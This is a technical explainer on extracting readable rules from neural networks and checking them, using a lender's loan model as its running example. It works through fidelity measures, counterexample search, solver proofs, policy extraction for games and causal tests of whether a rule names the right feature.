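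Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. The network refuses 10% of applicants and the rules refuse 8%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would refuse 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of applicants and both would approve 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%, so they would agree on 83.6%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that the rules cover:

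kappa = (0.930 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.57

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and approving everyone gives 0. The lender can tell from a kappa of 0.57 that something is wrong, but not that the problem is mainly with refusals, so a validator should also report the rates for approvals and refusals.

The same problem appears in research on language models that judge whether a text is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, a method for extracting rules from such judges. A second language model suggests concepts that could explain each verdict, such as "request to make a weapon". GloVE discards any concept not supported by the words that most influenced the judge, then merges similar concepts into general rules of the form "harmful if this is present, despite that".

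On the BeaverTails data set, GloVE's rules and those of an older method, GELPE, both matched the judge LlamaGuard on 73% of texts. Gajcin and colleagues also report the F1 score, which here is high only if the rules find most of the harmful texts and raise few false alarms. GloVE scored 0.70 and GELPE 0.16, a difference that fidelity, the share of texts matched, did not show. Across seven data sets and two judges, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 57% to 98%. Gajcin and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the test texts were separate from those used for extraction.

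Other researchers build the correction into their definition of fidelity. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, 2026) studied 50,718 Italian firms, with defaults in 1.4% of the yearly records. It defines fidelity as the average of the agreement rates for the two classes, so rules that never predict a default score 50%. The extracted rules averaged between 85.4% and 85.9%, depending on which facts about the firms the model used. The loan rules score 76% by this definition, not 93%, so comparing the 93% with Fabbretti and colleagues' figures would rank the two sets of rules in the wrong order. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) defines fidelity as an average error, so lower is better.

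### Finding where the rules fail

Exactly one of the repaired rules applies to each applicant, so the lender can trace every disagreement to a rule:

| Rule | Decision | Applicants | Disagreements with the network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | 50 | 13 | 74% |
| 2 | approve | 780 | 15 | 98% |
| 3 | approve | 140 | 30 | 79% |
| 4 | refuse | 30 | 12 | 60% |

Rule 2 covers most applicants and accounts for most of the 93%. Rule 4 has the lowest fidelity, but the lender would gain more from refining Rule 3, which has the most disagreements. TREPAN sets its priorities the same way as it grows a tree. At each step it expands the branch with the largest value of

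reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. Rule 3 scores 0.14 × 0.21 ≈ 0.03, and Rule 4 scores 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012.

Fidelity estimates for small groups are imprecise. With only 30 applicants, the true fidelity of Rule 4 could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The lender can easily narrow this range by running the network on a few hundred more applicants of this kind, since the lender doesn't need to know whether they repaid.

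Johansson and colleagues use cases held back from training to calculate a fidelity interval for every path of a decision tree. To judge a new case, their method adds it to the held-back cases twice, once with each answer the network might give, and estimates fidelity each time. The two estimates are the ends of the interval. The researchers tested this on a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a particular human enzyme. One rule with a single condition had an interval of 96% to 100%. Another rule had an interval of 45% to 66%, and they labelled it "indecisive". A lender could quote a rule to explain a refusal only when the rule's interval is high, and have a manager explain the other refusals.

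### When the test finds no disagreement

Suppose that improved rules agree with the network on every one of n test applicants. The true disagreement rate may still be above zero. The sample bound for synthesised rules limits it here too. There is only one candidate rule set, so the ln|H| term is zero, and δ = 0.05 leaves ln 20 ≈ 3 in the numerator. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that

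disagreement rate ≤ 3/n

For 1,000 applicants the limit is 0.3%, and for the 30 covered by Rule 4 it would be 10%. The lender must fix the rules before drawing the applicants, and must draw them independently and at random. If the lender adjusts the rules after a disagreement and retests them on the same applicants, the limit no longer holds.

Craven uses a similar calculation to decide when TREPAN can stop splitting a branch. If the network gives the same answer for every input sampled so far, TREPAN keeps sampling until the sample is large enough to establish, at a chosen confidence level, that exceptions are rare. For 95% confidence that exceptions make up at most 5% of inputs, his formula requires 52 inputs and the 3/n bound requires 60. The numbers differ slightly because his formula approximates the exact probabilities.

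A limit of 0.3% still allows 150 disagreements a year among 50,000 applicants, and all of them could involve the same kind of person. The lender would need a proof or a deliberate search for counterexamples to rule out disagreement. The limit also applies only to the population the test applicants came from.

Gajcin and colleagues' tests on altered texts show how far fidelity can fall when the inputs change. They added unrelated content before and after texts from OpenAIMod, another data set for detecting harmful content. The accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 points, while that of the rules extracted from it rose by 4. The researchers present this as evidence that the rules are robust, but the rules now described the judge much less accurately. On the unaltered data set, the judge had been one point more accurate than the rules. If that was also true of the 100 texts they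 chose to alter, the rules were 32 points more accurate than the judge after the change. The two must then have disagreed on at least 32% of the altered texts, so fidelity was at most 68%, compared with 83% before.

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using data from only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to its outputs. In that range, the formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. In the lowest tenth of incomes, this fell to 29%. In the highest tenth it stayed at about 65%, but the network was so inaccurate there that the formula predicted real prices better. A lender that monitored only fidelity would notice the drop in the lowest tenth but not the network's inaccuracy in the highest.

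### How much of the network's advantage survives

A lender usually trains a network because it expects better predictions than from a simple model, and extracting rules can lose that advantage. In Eshbaugh's medical insurance experiment, the formula fitted to the network followed the network closely but predicted real costs worse than a formula fitted directly to the data.

Craven and Shavlik made the same comparison for TREPAN in 1995. They grew one set of trees from the networks' answers and another directly from the training data, using a standard program called C4.5. The figures below are percentages on held-out cases, except for the leads, which are in points:

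| Data set | Directly learned tree | Extracted tree | Network | Network's lead over direct tree | Extracted tree's lead over direct tree | Cases where extracted tree and network disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| DNA promoters | 84.4 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 14.3 |
| Protein coding | 90.3 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Congressional voting | 89.2 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

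The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly learned ones on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter data. They retained 80% of the network's accuracy advantage on heart disease but only 29% on protein coding. They were also small, because Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests. On protein coding, the extracted trees averaged 10 tests and the directly learned ones 155, though a single TREPAN test can combine several conditions, as in "at least 2 of these 3".

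High fidelity alone would not have guaranteed this success. An extracted tree's accuracy can fall below the network's by as much as the share of cases on which they disagree (1 − fidelity). The extracted tree is therefore certain to beat the direct tree only if that share is smaller than the network's lead over the direct tree. That was true only for heart disease. On the other three data sets, the result depended on whether the disagreements fell where the network was right or where it was wrong. Likewise, 93% fidelity guarantees that the loan rules keep some of their network's advantage over a simple model only if that advantage is more than seven percentage points. Lenders should measure the rules' accuracy directly instead of inferring it from fidelity.

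### Rudin's case for learning rules directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should usually learn readable rules from the data instead of training a network. She points out that if extracted rules agreed with a network on every input, nobody would need the network. Rules that agree on only 90% of inputs are wrong about the network's behavior on the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Developers avoid this problem when they use the rules themselves to make the decisions.

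This matters more if readable rules can be about as accurate as networks. Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit or criminal records, carefully built simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her milder proposal is that organisations selling opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

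Results from Johansson and colleagues partly support Rudin's claim about accuracy, which she limits to data with meaningful features. On average, their trees were right on 78% of cases and the networks on 81%. On the two credit data sets, the trees were within one point of the networks (64.7% against 64.9%, and 84.2% against 85.0%). Although these trees were extracted, they show that a tree of nearly equal accuracy exists, which is what Rudin's argument requires. However, the trees for the first credit data set had an average size of 149, presumably counting every branching point and end point, and few people would call that readable. On the sonar signals, the tree was 12 points less accurate than the network, which is consistent with Rudin's claim because each column is a raw reading with little meaning of its own.

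Fabbretti and colleagues' best model, which combines many decision trees, scored 90.1% on the average of the two class accuracies, while logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors, scored 55.1%. This gap seems to count against Rudin, but logistic regression's score is close to the 50% expected by chance, possibly in part because of how they prepared the data. They coded categories such as region and sector as ordinary numbers, which suits trees much better than a weighted sum. They also didn't report a comparison with short rules learned directly from the data, the alternative Rudin has in mind.

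A better objection is that TREPAN's extracted trees beat the directly learned ones. A network can smooth out chance patterns in the training data and label as many new examples as the extraction program needs. But this supports using a network to find good rules, which was one of Zhou's two goals. A lender that then discards the network and decides by the rules has done what Rudin recommends, so the only disagreement is about how to find the rules. C4.5 is also a weak baseline by now, because it picks one test at a time without looking ahead, while some newer programs search for the most accurate small rule set.

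Rudin's argument is less useful to a validator who has to judge letters explaining the decisions of a network already in use. Replacing the network may take a year, and refused applicants need correct reasons in the meantime. Fidelity intervals for each rule partly address her point that people can't tell when an explanation is wrong, but applicants in regions where the rules are unreliable still lack an explanation.

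For the third lender, Rudin's advice looks right. The lender found no clear difference in accuracy between the network and the four rules, so it has little reason to keep a network whose refusals the rules reproduce only 55% of the time. It could let the rules decide all applications, once it has tested them for losses and unfair treatment. The choice would be harder for a lender whose network had a large, well-measured lead in accuracy. Both lenders should include in their validation files the accuracy of a simple model learned directly from the same data, because nobody can assess the case for extraction without it.

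### Repeating the extraction

Extraction often involves chance, for example when the software generates artificial inputs at random, so a second run on the same network may give different rules. To measure stability, the lender can run both rule sets on the same held-out applicants and count how often they give the same decision. High fidelity limits the difference, but two rule sets that each agree with the network on 93% of applicants could still disagree with each other on as many as 14%.

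Fabbretti and colleagues show two rule sets for the same model with almost identical fidelity, 85.3% and 85.2%. Both flag firms at least nine years old with very low cash flow. One also flags firms with accumulated losses, while the other also flags firms severely short of working capital, and large, old firms in sectors where many others default. A firm that asked why the model had flagged it could get a different explanation depending on which rule set the lender had kept. Repeating only the fidelity measurement would not reveal this difference, so the lender should compare the rules as well as their decisions.

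Fidelity can also vary between runs. Gajcin and colleagues tested the full GloVE method in two separate experiments, and on OpenAIMod its rules matched Granite Guardian on 83% of texts in one and 74% in the other. They don't explain the difference, but GloVE relies at several steps on language models, whose answers may have varied. A single run can't show how much of a result is due to chance, and Cavalcante and Rocha used only one random seed.

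If the lender retrains the network, the old rules describe a model that no longer makes the decisions. Suppose the new network decides differently on 5% of applicants. The old rules had 93% fidelity, so their fidelity to the new network must be between 88% and 98%. At 88%, the rules could miss most of the new network's refusals, because 5% of the 1,000 test applicants is 50 people and the old network refused only 100. If the new network approves 50 of the 55 people whom the rules and the old network both refused, it refuses only 50 people in total, and the rules match five of those refusals. The share of refusals that the rules reproduce would fall from 55% to 10%.

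Retraining can change a network's decisions without changing its accuracy, since two networks that are each 86% accurate can disagree on up to 28% of applicants. The lender should therefore compare the rules with the network again after every retraining, before it sends another letter. If the old rules no longer fit, it has to extract new ones and find out whether they differ because the network changed or because extraction is unstable. To find out which, it can extract several rule sets from each network. If sets from the same network differ as much as sets from different networks, the lender can learn little from the new rules about what retraining changed.

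## Searching for counterexamples and proving agreement

Random testing can miss a rare disagreement between a network and the rules extracted from it. If the two disagree about one applicant in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random applicants has about a 90% chance of finding no disagreement. A deliberate search tests inputs where disagreement is likely, and a proof can show that a whole region of inputs contains none.

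### Learning an automaton from a network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) develops a counterexample search for recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the state vector, after each symbol. The extracted rules form a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Each symbol moves the automaton to its next state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence.

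Suppose the third lender has a second network that reads repayment histories, with p for a paid month and m for a missed one. The network refuses anyone who has ever missed two months in a row, but the lender doesn't know this. Weiss and colleagues use L*, a learning algorithm from 1987, which asks membership queries and equivalence queries. A membership query asks how the network classifies one sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every sequence and, if it doesn't, asks for a counterexample. The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, with the network in place of the specification:

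1. The learner asks about the empty history, p and m. The network approves all three, so the learner proposes an automaton with one state that approves everyone.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample mm, which the network refuses.
3. The learner now checks what one more missed month does to each history. It leaves the empty history approved but turns m into a refusal, so these two histories need different states. The network already refuses mm, which therefore needs a third state.
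4. Adding any single month to these histories leads back to one of the three states. The learner proposes the three-state automaton, which agrees with the network.

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many sequences, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them. Their software groups the network's state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a second, rougher automaton. It then follows both automata along the same sequences. When they disagree on a sequence, it runs the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If the learner's automaton was wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, state vectors that behave differently must share a region, so the software splits the region, a step called refinement, and starts the comparison again.

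Every counterexample is genuine, because the software checks it on the network. But the two automata can agree and both differ from the network. In one experiment, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

The method works well on networks with simple behaviour. In 36 of 54 experiments on small artificial languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on, within a 30-second limit. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise balanced brackets and gave each search 400 seconds. For one network, the guided search produced an automaton that handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences. Random sampling produced an automaton that handled only two levels and agreed on 87.12%.

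### The email network

Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. But the guided search soon found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

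Much of the difference comes from the size of the alphabet. With 38 symbols, only about one random string in 2.1 million ends in ".net". The test strings were no more help, because they came from the same generator as the training strings. Weiss and colleagues conclude that people should interpret test-set results with extreme caution.

The search exposed errors in the network but didn't produce usable rules. After 178 seconds the learner proposed an automaton with 134 states, and the next round ran out of time. The automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The researchers suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to reproduce. They needed a definition of a valid address before they could call "25.net" an error. In the same way, a counterexample shows the lender only that the rules and the network differ, and the lender needs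 its policy or repayment records to decide which is wrong.

A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to unlimited depth, and in the bracket experiments each counterexample extended it by only one level. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars that can handle nesting. The method needs only yes-or-no answers from the network, so it also works on transformers, the networks behind current language models. It again answers equivalence queries by random sampling, but it samples trees instead of flat sequences and estimates how far the network departs from any grammar of this kind. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to reduce one common type of transformer to an automaton with numerical weights on its transitions, but concludes that computational obstacles still prevent verifying practical language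 models this way.

### Turning a rule into a constraint problem

For some networks, software can check a rule on every possible input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the third lender's network had only two inputs, the debt ratio d and the income y in thousands, and computed

a = max(0, d − 0.40)

b = max(0, y − 80)

score = 100a − 0.5b − 4

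It refuses an applicant whose score is 0 or more. To check whether it refuses everyone covered by Rule 1, a solver looks for the opposite, an applicant with d ≥ 0.45 and a score below 0. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases. Within each case the score is a plain linear formula:

| Unit a | Unit b | Score | Is there an applicant with d ≥ 0.45 and a score below 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
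| off (d ≤ 0.40) | off (y ≤ 80) | −4 | No, d can't be both at most 0.40 and at least 0.45 |
| off (d ≤ 0.40) | on (y > 80) | 36 − 0.5y | No, for the same reason |
| on (d > 0.40) | off (y ≤ 80) | 100d − 44 | No, the score is at least 1 |
| on (d > 0.40) | on (y > 80) | 100d − 0.5y − 4 | Yes, d = 0.46 and y = 90 give −3 |

The solver has found the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.46 and an income of 90, whom Rule 1 refuses and this network approves. It can also help repair the rule. If Rule 1 covered only incomes up to 82, the lowest possible score in the last row would be 45 − 41 − 4 = 0, so the network would refuse everyone the rule covers. This proves that the rule and the network agree on every applicant in the region, including those no test would have sampled.

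The same check on Rule 2 finds a narrow band of disagreement. The rule approves applicants with an income between 40 and 80 and a debt ratio from 0.44 up to 0.45, but the network refuses them. A random test would find this band only if enough of the sampled applicants happened to fall into it.

Two units give four cases, but 50 give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers avoid listing them all by discarding many at once, just as the condition d ≥ 0.45 ruled out both rows with unit a off.

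A proof of this kind applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses solvers to compare programs with small circuits inside transformers, notes that its proofs don't cover rounding when software runs the circuit. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and an income of 82 scores exactly 0 in exact arithmetic, so a tiny rounding error could turn her refusal into an approval. The lender should run the deployed software on cases like hers, or prove the rule with a small margin for rounding error.

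### How hard checking can get

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm studies how the difficulty of such checks depends on the form of the rules. He considers three forms:

- Propositional rules compare single inputs with thresholds, as the loan rules do.
- Oblique rules compare weighted sums with thresholds, for example "refuse if 100 × debt ratio − 0.5 × income is at least 4".
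- M-of-N rules require at least, at most or exactly a given number of the listed conditions to hold.

For ReLU networks, he proves that checking any of these is co-NP-complete. Once someone has a counterexample to a false rule, they can disprove the rule by running the network on it. But no known method proves every true rule in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

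To show that the problem is this hard, Wurm builds a ReLU network from a logic puzzle so that the rule "the output is always below 1" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Since this rule uses only simple thresholds, the difficulty comes from the network, and the lender can't avoid it by writing simpler rules. The proof that the problem is no harder than this works like the table above. Once someone states which units are on and which inequalities hold, only a system of linear conditions remains, which software can solve quickly.

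The same result covers monotonicity rules, such as "a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal". A checker can use two copies of the network to search for a pair of applicants who differ only in income and whose decisions break the rule.

These results describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that problems in this class are often manageable in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have made one important type of solver between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. A lender with three inputs and a small network has a good chance of getting an answer, but if the solver runs out of time, the lender learns nothing new about the rule.

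### Why finite rules can't fix a numerical output

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is free of contradictions and leaves only one function that a ReLU network could compute, that function must be constant.

Suppose, for example, that the lender sets interest rates by its network's score and wants rules that predict the score. One rule could state that a debt ratio between 0.50 and 0.51 with an income below 80 gives a score between 6 and 7. This network's score rises evenly across that range, but another network's score could rise slowly at first and then faster, and still satisfy the same rule. Rules with narrower ranges would allow smaller differences between the two networks' scores, but no finite set of such rules would exclude every difference.

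The proof generalises this to any ReLU network that isn't constant. The output of such a network must have a nonzero slope in some region. Inside that region, Wurm finds a box small enough that each rule applies either to all inputs in it or to none. He then changes the network so that each input in the box gets an output that the original network gave to a different input in the box. This changes the function, but every rule still holds.

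Here, a set of rules is "free of contradictions" if at least one ReLU network obeys all of them. No ReLU network can obey both "the score is 0 if income is below 40" and "the score is 1 if income is at least 40", because its output can't jump from 0 to 1. A search for conflicts would miss this because the two rules never apply to the same person.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to class labels, because labels do jump. Three rules determine every decision of the two-input network:

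- Refuse if income is at most 80 and the debt ratio is at least 0.44.
- Refuse if income is above 80 and 100 × debt ratio − 0.5 × income is at least 4.
- Approve everyone else.

The network's decisions are not constant. Wurm's argument fails for them because inputs in a small box away from the boundary all have the same label, so exchanging their outputs changes nothing. The theorem therefore limits rules for prices, risk scores and interest rates, but exact rules for approvals and refusals are still possible. These rules may need sloping conditions like the one in the second rule, since a finite number of plain thresholds can only approximate a sloping boundary.

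### Earlier and later proofs about extracted rules

Thrun verified extracted rules in 1994, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, although Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted this before his own work. Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit a range of possible outputs. To prove that all inputs in some region belong to a class, Thrun assumes that the network's output falls in the range for the opposite class. He then passes the ranges forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing them each time. If a range becomes empty, no input in the region can produce the assumed output, so the rule is proved.

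The repaired Rule 1 illustrates the forward step. For debt ratios from 0.45 to 1, a lies between 0.05 and 0.60, and for incomes up to 82, b lies between 0 and 2. The score is therefore at least 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, which rules out an approval without splitting into cases. However, the method can fail to prove a correct rule because it treats layers separately, which discards information about how units depend on one another.

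Thrun also used his method to find rules, starting from a single example and widening the region around it as long as the proof succeeded. From a network that modelled a robot arm, he extracted rules about which joint positions would hit a table. One rule with two conditions covered 17.1% of all positions, but 10,000 rules together covered only 84.4%. The uncovered positions lay mostly near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe positions, which a finite number of such rules cannot cover completely.

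Wurm's claim to be first is therefore wrong if it refers to verification in general. Wurm also classifies the different checks by difficulty, which Thrun's paper doesn't do.

Prophecy, a tool from 2019, is another earlier attempt. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a new version that calls the Marabou solver automatically. The tool's rules are about neurons inside the network, for instance "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 2". It learns them from a decision tree, then tries to prove the one that covers the most training examples for a given answer.

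Prophecy proves a rule only within a box around the training examples that support it, so the proof doesn't cover every input that satisfies the rule. The box spans the lowest to the highest value of each input and each neuron in the layer among those examples. Marabou searches this box for an input to which the network gives a different answer. If the proof fails, Prophecy limits the neurons to their values for one example and, if necessary, limits the inputs to that example too. This last attempt always succeeds, but it proves only that the network gives the expected answer on that one known input. A validator should therefore check which region a Prophecy proof covers.

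Gopinath and colleagues tested the tool on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5, supported by 4,332 training images, in 15 seconds. The rule left little to prove, because it concerns a final layer of ten neurons, apparently one for each digit, and its conditions already put the neuron for 5 above eight of the other nine. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer. Marabou proved that inputs in the rule's box could not be classified as 4 to 9, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

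Prophecy's rules for CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, have only statistical support. They use 3 to 6 of CLIP's 263,168 recorded neuron values to predict whether it has classified a picture of a car or truck correctly. The published figures don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules show potential. The percentages imply 149 test images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly, or 67%. When the rules for correct answers applied, CLIP was also right 67% of the time, so they were no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. The rule for wrong answers applied to only 11 test images and was correct for 4 of them.

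### Compiling many trees into one

Proving agreement is simpler when the source model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Inputs that fall on the same side of every threshold in the forest get the same votes. A single tree that reproduces the majority vote for each group of such inputs therefore agrees with the forest on every possible input.

Suppose three trees decide by majority vote. One votes to refuse applicants with a debt ratio of at least 0.45, another those with incomes below 40, and the third those with under five years in the job. An equivalent single tree tests the debt ratio, then income, and tests years in the job only if the first two votes are split. It contains five tests, whereas the original trees contain one each.

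*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same decisions. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that finding this tree is NP-hard and that the algorithm's running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. The tree can also be as deep as the sum of the original trees' depths, so ten trees of depth 5 could produce one of depth 50. A faster variant also guarantees identical decisions, but its tree may be larger than necessary.

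Many branches of these trees hardly matter for classifying real cases. In experiments on six data sets, pruning those branches made the trees much simpler without making the predictions worse. But a pruned tree may no longer match the forest on every input, so the lender has to measure its fidelity or prove that it still agrees with the forest.

### Extracting rules for a sequence of decisions

Some models make a series of decisions in which each affects the next, whereas a loan decision stands alone. Such a model follows a policy, which is a function that chooses an action for every situation, such as which way to move the paddle in the video game Pong. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) replaced neural network policies with decision trees that solvers could check.

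A policy can have high fidelity and still perform badly. For example, a walker starts in the middle of a corridor that runs 32 steps each way. Reaching the right end earns 98.5 points, reaching the left end earns nothing, and taking a hatch one step before the left end earns 99. The best policy is to walk left and take the hatch. "Always go left" matches it at every step except the hatch but earns nothing, while "always go right" differs at almost every step but earns 98.5. Bastani and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that counting matching actions can rank a bad policy above a good one.

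Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore takes into account how much each decision matters:

1. Run the network and record the situations it encounters and the actions it chooses.
2. Draw a training sample from these records. Favour situations where the worst action would lose far more future reward than the best one.
3. Train a decision tree on the sample.
4. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network might never have reached, so record what the network would do in them.
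5. Add the new records to the old ones and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

For Atari Pong, 80 rounds of VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the network did. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a related algorithm, but it depends on a mathematical property that decision trees lack. VIPER's trees therefore need separate checks, and the researchers verified correctness, stability and robustness.

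To test correctness, the researchers used a simplified Pong in which the player has to keep the ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. They then wrote the tree's decisions and the ball's movements as linear conditions and used a solver to search for a starting position from which the player would lose. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They tried two separate fixes, adding a test at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer, and the solver proved that the player never loses with either one. No check took more than 5 seconds.

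The solver also proved that a decision tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

A controller is stable if it returns the system to its resting position after a small disturbance. The network for the pole and cart and the tree extracted from it both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall too far. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a new tree from a conventional controller designed for stability. They proved that this tree is stable, again using an approximation of the physics.

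Robustness means that a small change in the situation doesn't change the action. The researchers calculated how much each of five situations could change before the Atari tree's action changed. Each calculation took under 3 seconds. The same calculation for a network took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of the situations and didn't finish within an hour in the fifth. This difference in time is the main reason to verify a tree instead of a network.

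Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, questioned whether imitating a network is the best way to find a small tree. They found that small VIPER trees waste some of their few tests on situations that their own policy never reaches. They instead used a solver to search for the tree of a given size with the highest expected reward. With seven tests, such trees came close to the best possible performance in 8 of 13 problems. The method requires a complete model of how actions change the situation and is practical only for small problems.

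*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) disputes one of VIPER's reported advantages. Bastani and colleagues had needed 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as with VIPER, when their training sample ignored how much each decision mattered. On the original Atari game, Kohler and colleagues found that both approaches performed about equally well with the same number of nodes. They suggest that the results may conflict because they used a different type of tree or because their network estimated future rewards poorly. Their trees can also compare two inputs directly. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two of the simulated robots.

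### When a proof about the rules covers the model

The proof that the repaired Pong tree never loses is useful because the tree itself plays the game, but the proof shows nothing about the network. The losing position near the edge affected only the tree, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other weaknesses. Similarly, if the third lender's staff decide by the extracted rules, a proof about those rules covers every decision in which the staff apply them correctly.

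If the network keeps making the decisions, the lender also needs a proof that the rules agree with it on the region concerned. Suppose the lender wants to show that nobody with a debt ratio of at least 0.45 and an income of at most 82 gets a loan. Rule 1 refuses all such applicants, and the solver proved that the two-input network does too. No such proof is possible for incomes above 82, because the applicant with an income of 90 is a counterexample. A property that compares two applicants, such as monotonicity, carries over from the rules to the network only if both applicants lie in regions of proven agreement.

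High fidelity is weaker evidence of agreement than a proof. With 93% fidelity, the network could still approve every applicant of a kind that the rules always refuse, as long as that kind makes up no more than 7% of applicants.

Sometimes the network is too complicated for a solver, so researchers check the rules against a simpler stand-in. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* then requires that the rules match the stand-in and that the stand-in match the original network on the same inputs. If the second match has been checked only on a sample, the lender has a proof about the stand-in and a statistical estimate for the network. Retraining the network invalidates the second match, even if the proof about the rules and the stand-in is still correct.

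## Testing whether extracted rules give the model's reasons and whether those reasons are sound

A refusal letter based on Rule 1 tells an applicant that the third lender refused her because her debt ratio was at least 0.45. Fidelity tests can show that the network usually refuses people with such ratios. They can't show that the ratio is the cause, since the network could be responding to something that tends to accompany heavy debts, or that the ratio is a sound reason to refuse anyone. A validator has to check these three things separately, because a rule that passes one check may still fail the next.

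Proving that the extracted rule and the network agree on every possible input answers the first two questions together, at least for the facts the network receives. The proof covers unusual applicants for whom two facts that normally occur together do not. A sample of real applicants may contain very few of them.

### A rule that names the wrong feature

Suppose a network refuses everyone who missed a payment in the past year and ignores all its other inputs. Missed payments usually lead to late fees, so the two entries agree for 98% of applicants:

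| | Paid a late fee | Paid no late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 490 | 10 |
| Missed no payment | 10 | 490 |

An extraction program could return the rule "refuse if the applicant paid a late fee, otherwise approve". This rule matches the network's decisions on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 98%, but the network never uses the late-fee entry. So an applicant who reads the rule in her refusal letter and persuades her bank to cancel the fee will be refused again.

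The validator can expose the mistake with an intervention, changing one thing while holding everything else fixed. Here the validator replaces each late-fee entry with the result of a coin toss, then runs the network and the rule again. The network's decisions stay the same and the rule's become random, so agreement falls to about 50%.

The fall in agreement doesn't by itself show which feature the network uses. Agreement would also fall to about 50% if the validator randomised missed payments instead, because the network's decisions would change and the rule's wouldn't. The validator should therefore count changes in the network's own decisions, of which there are none in the first test and about 500 in the second.

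Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence. Suppose a network refuses any applicant with at least two of three warning signs: a missed payment, a late fee and a reminder letter. If an applicant has all three, removing any one of them leaves the refusal in place, so testing each sign separately would suggest that none of them affects the decision. Removing two at once would change it. Features that usually occur together need testing in groups as well as individually.

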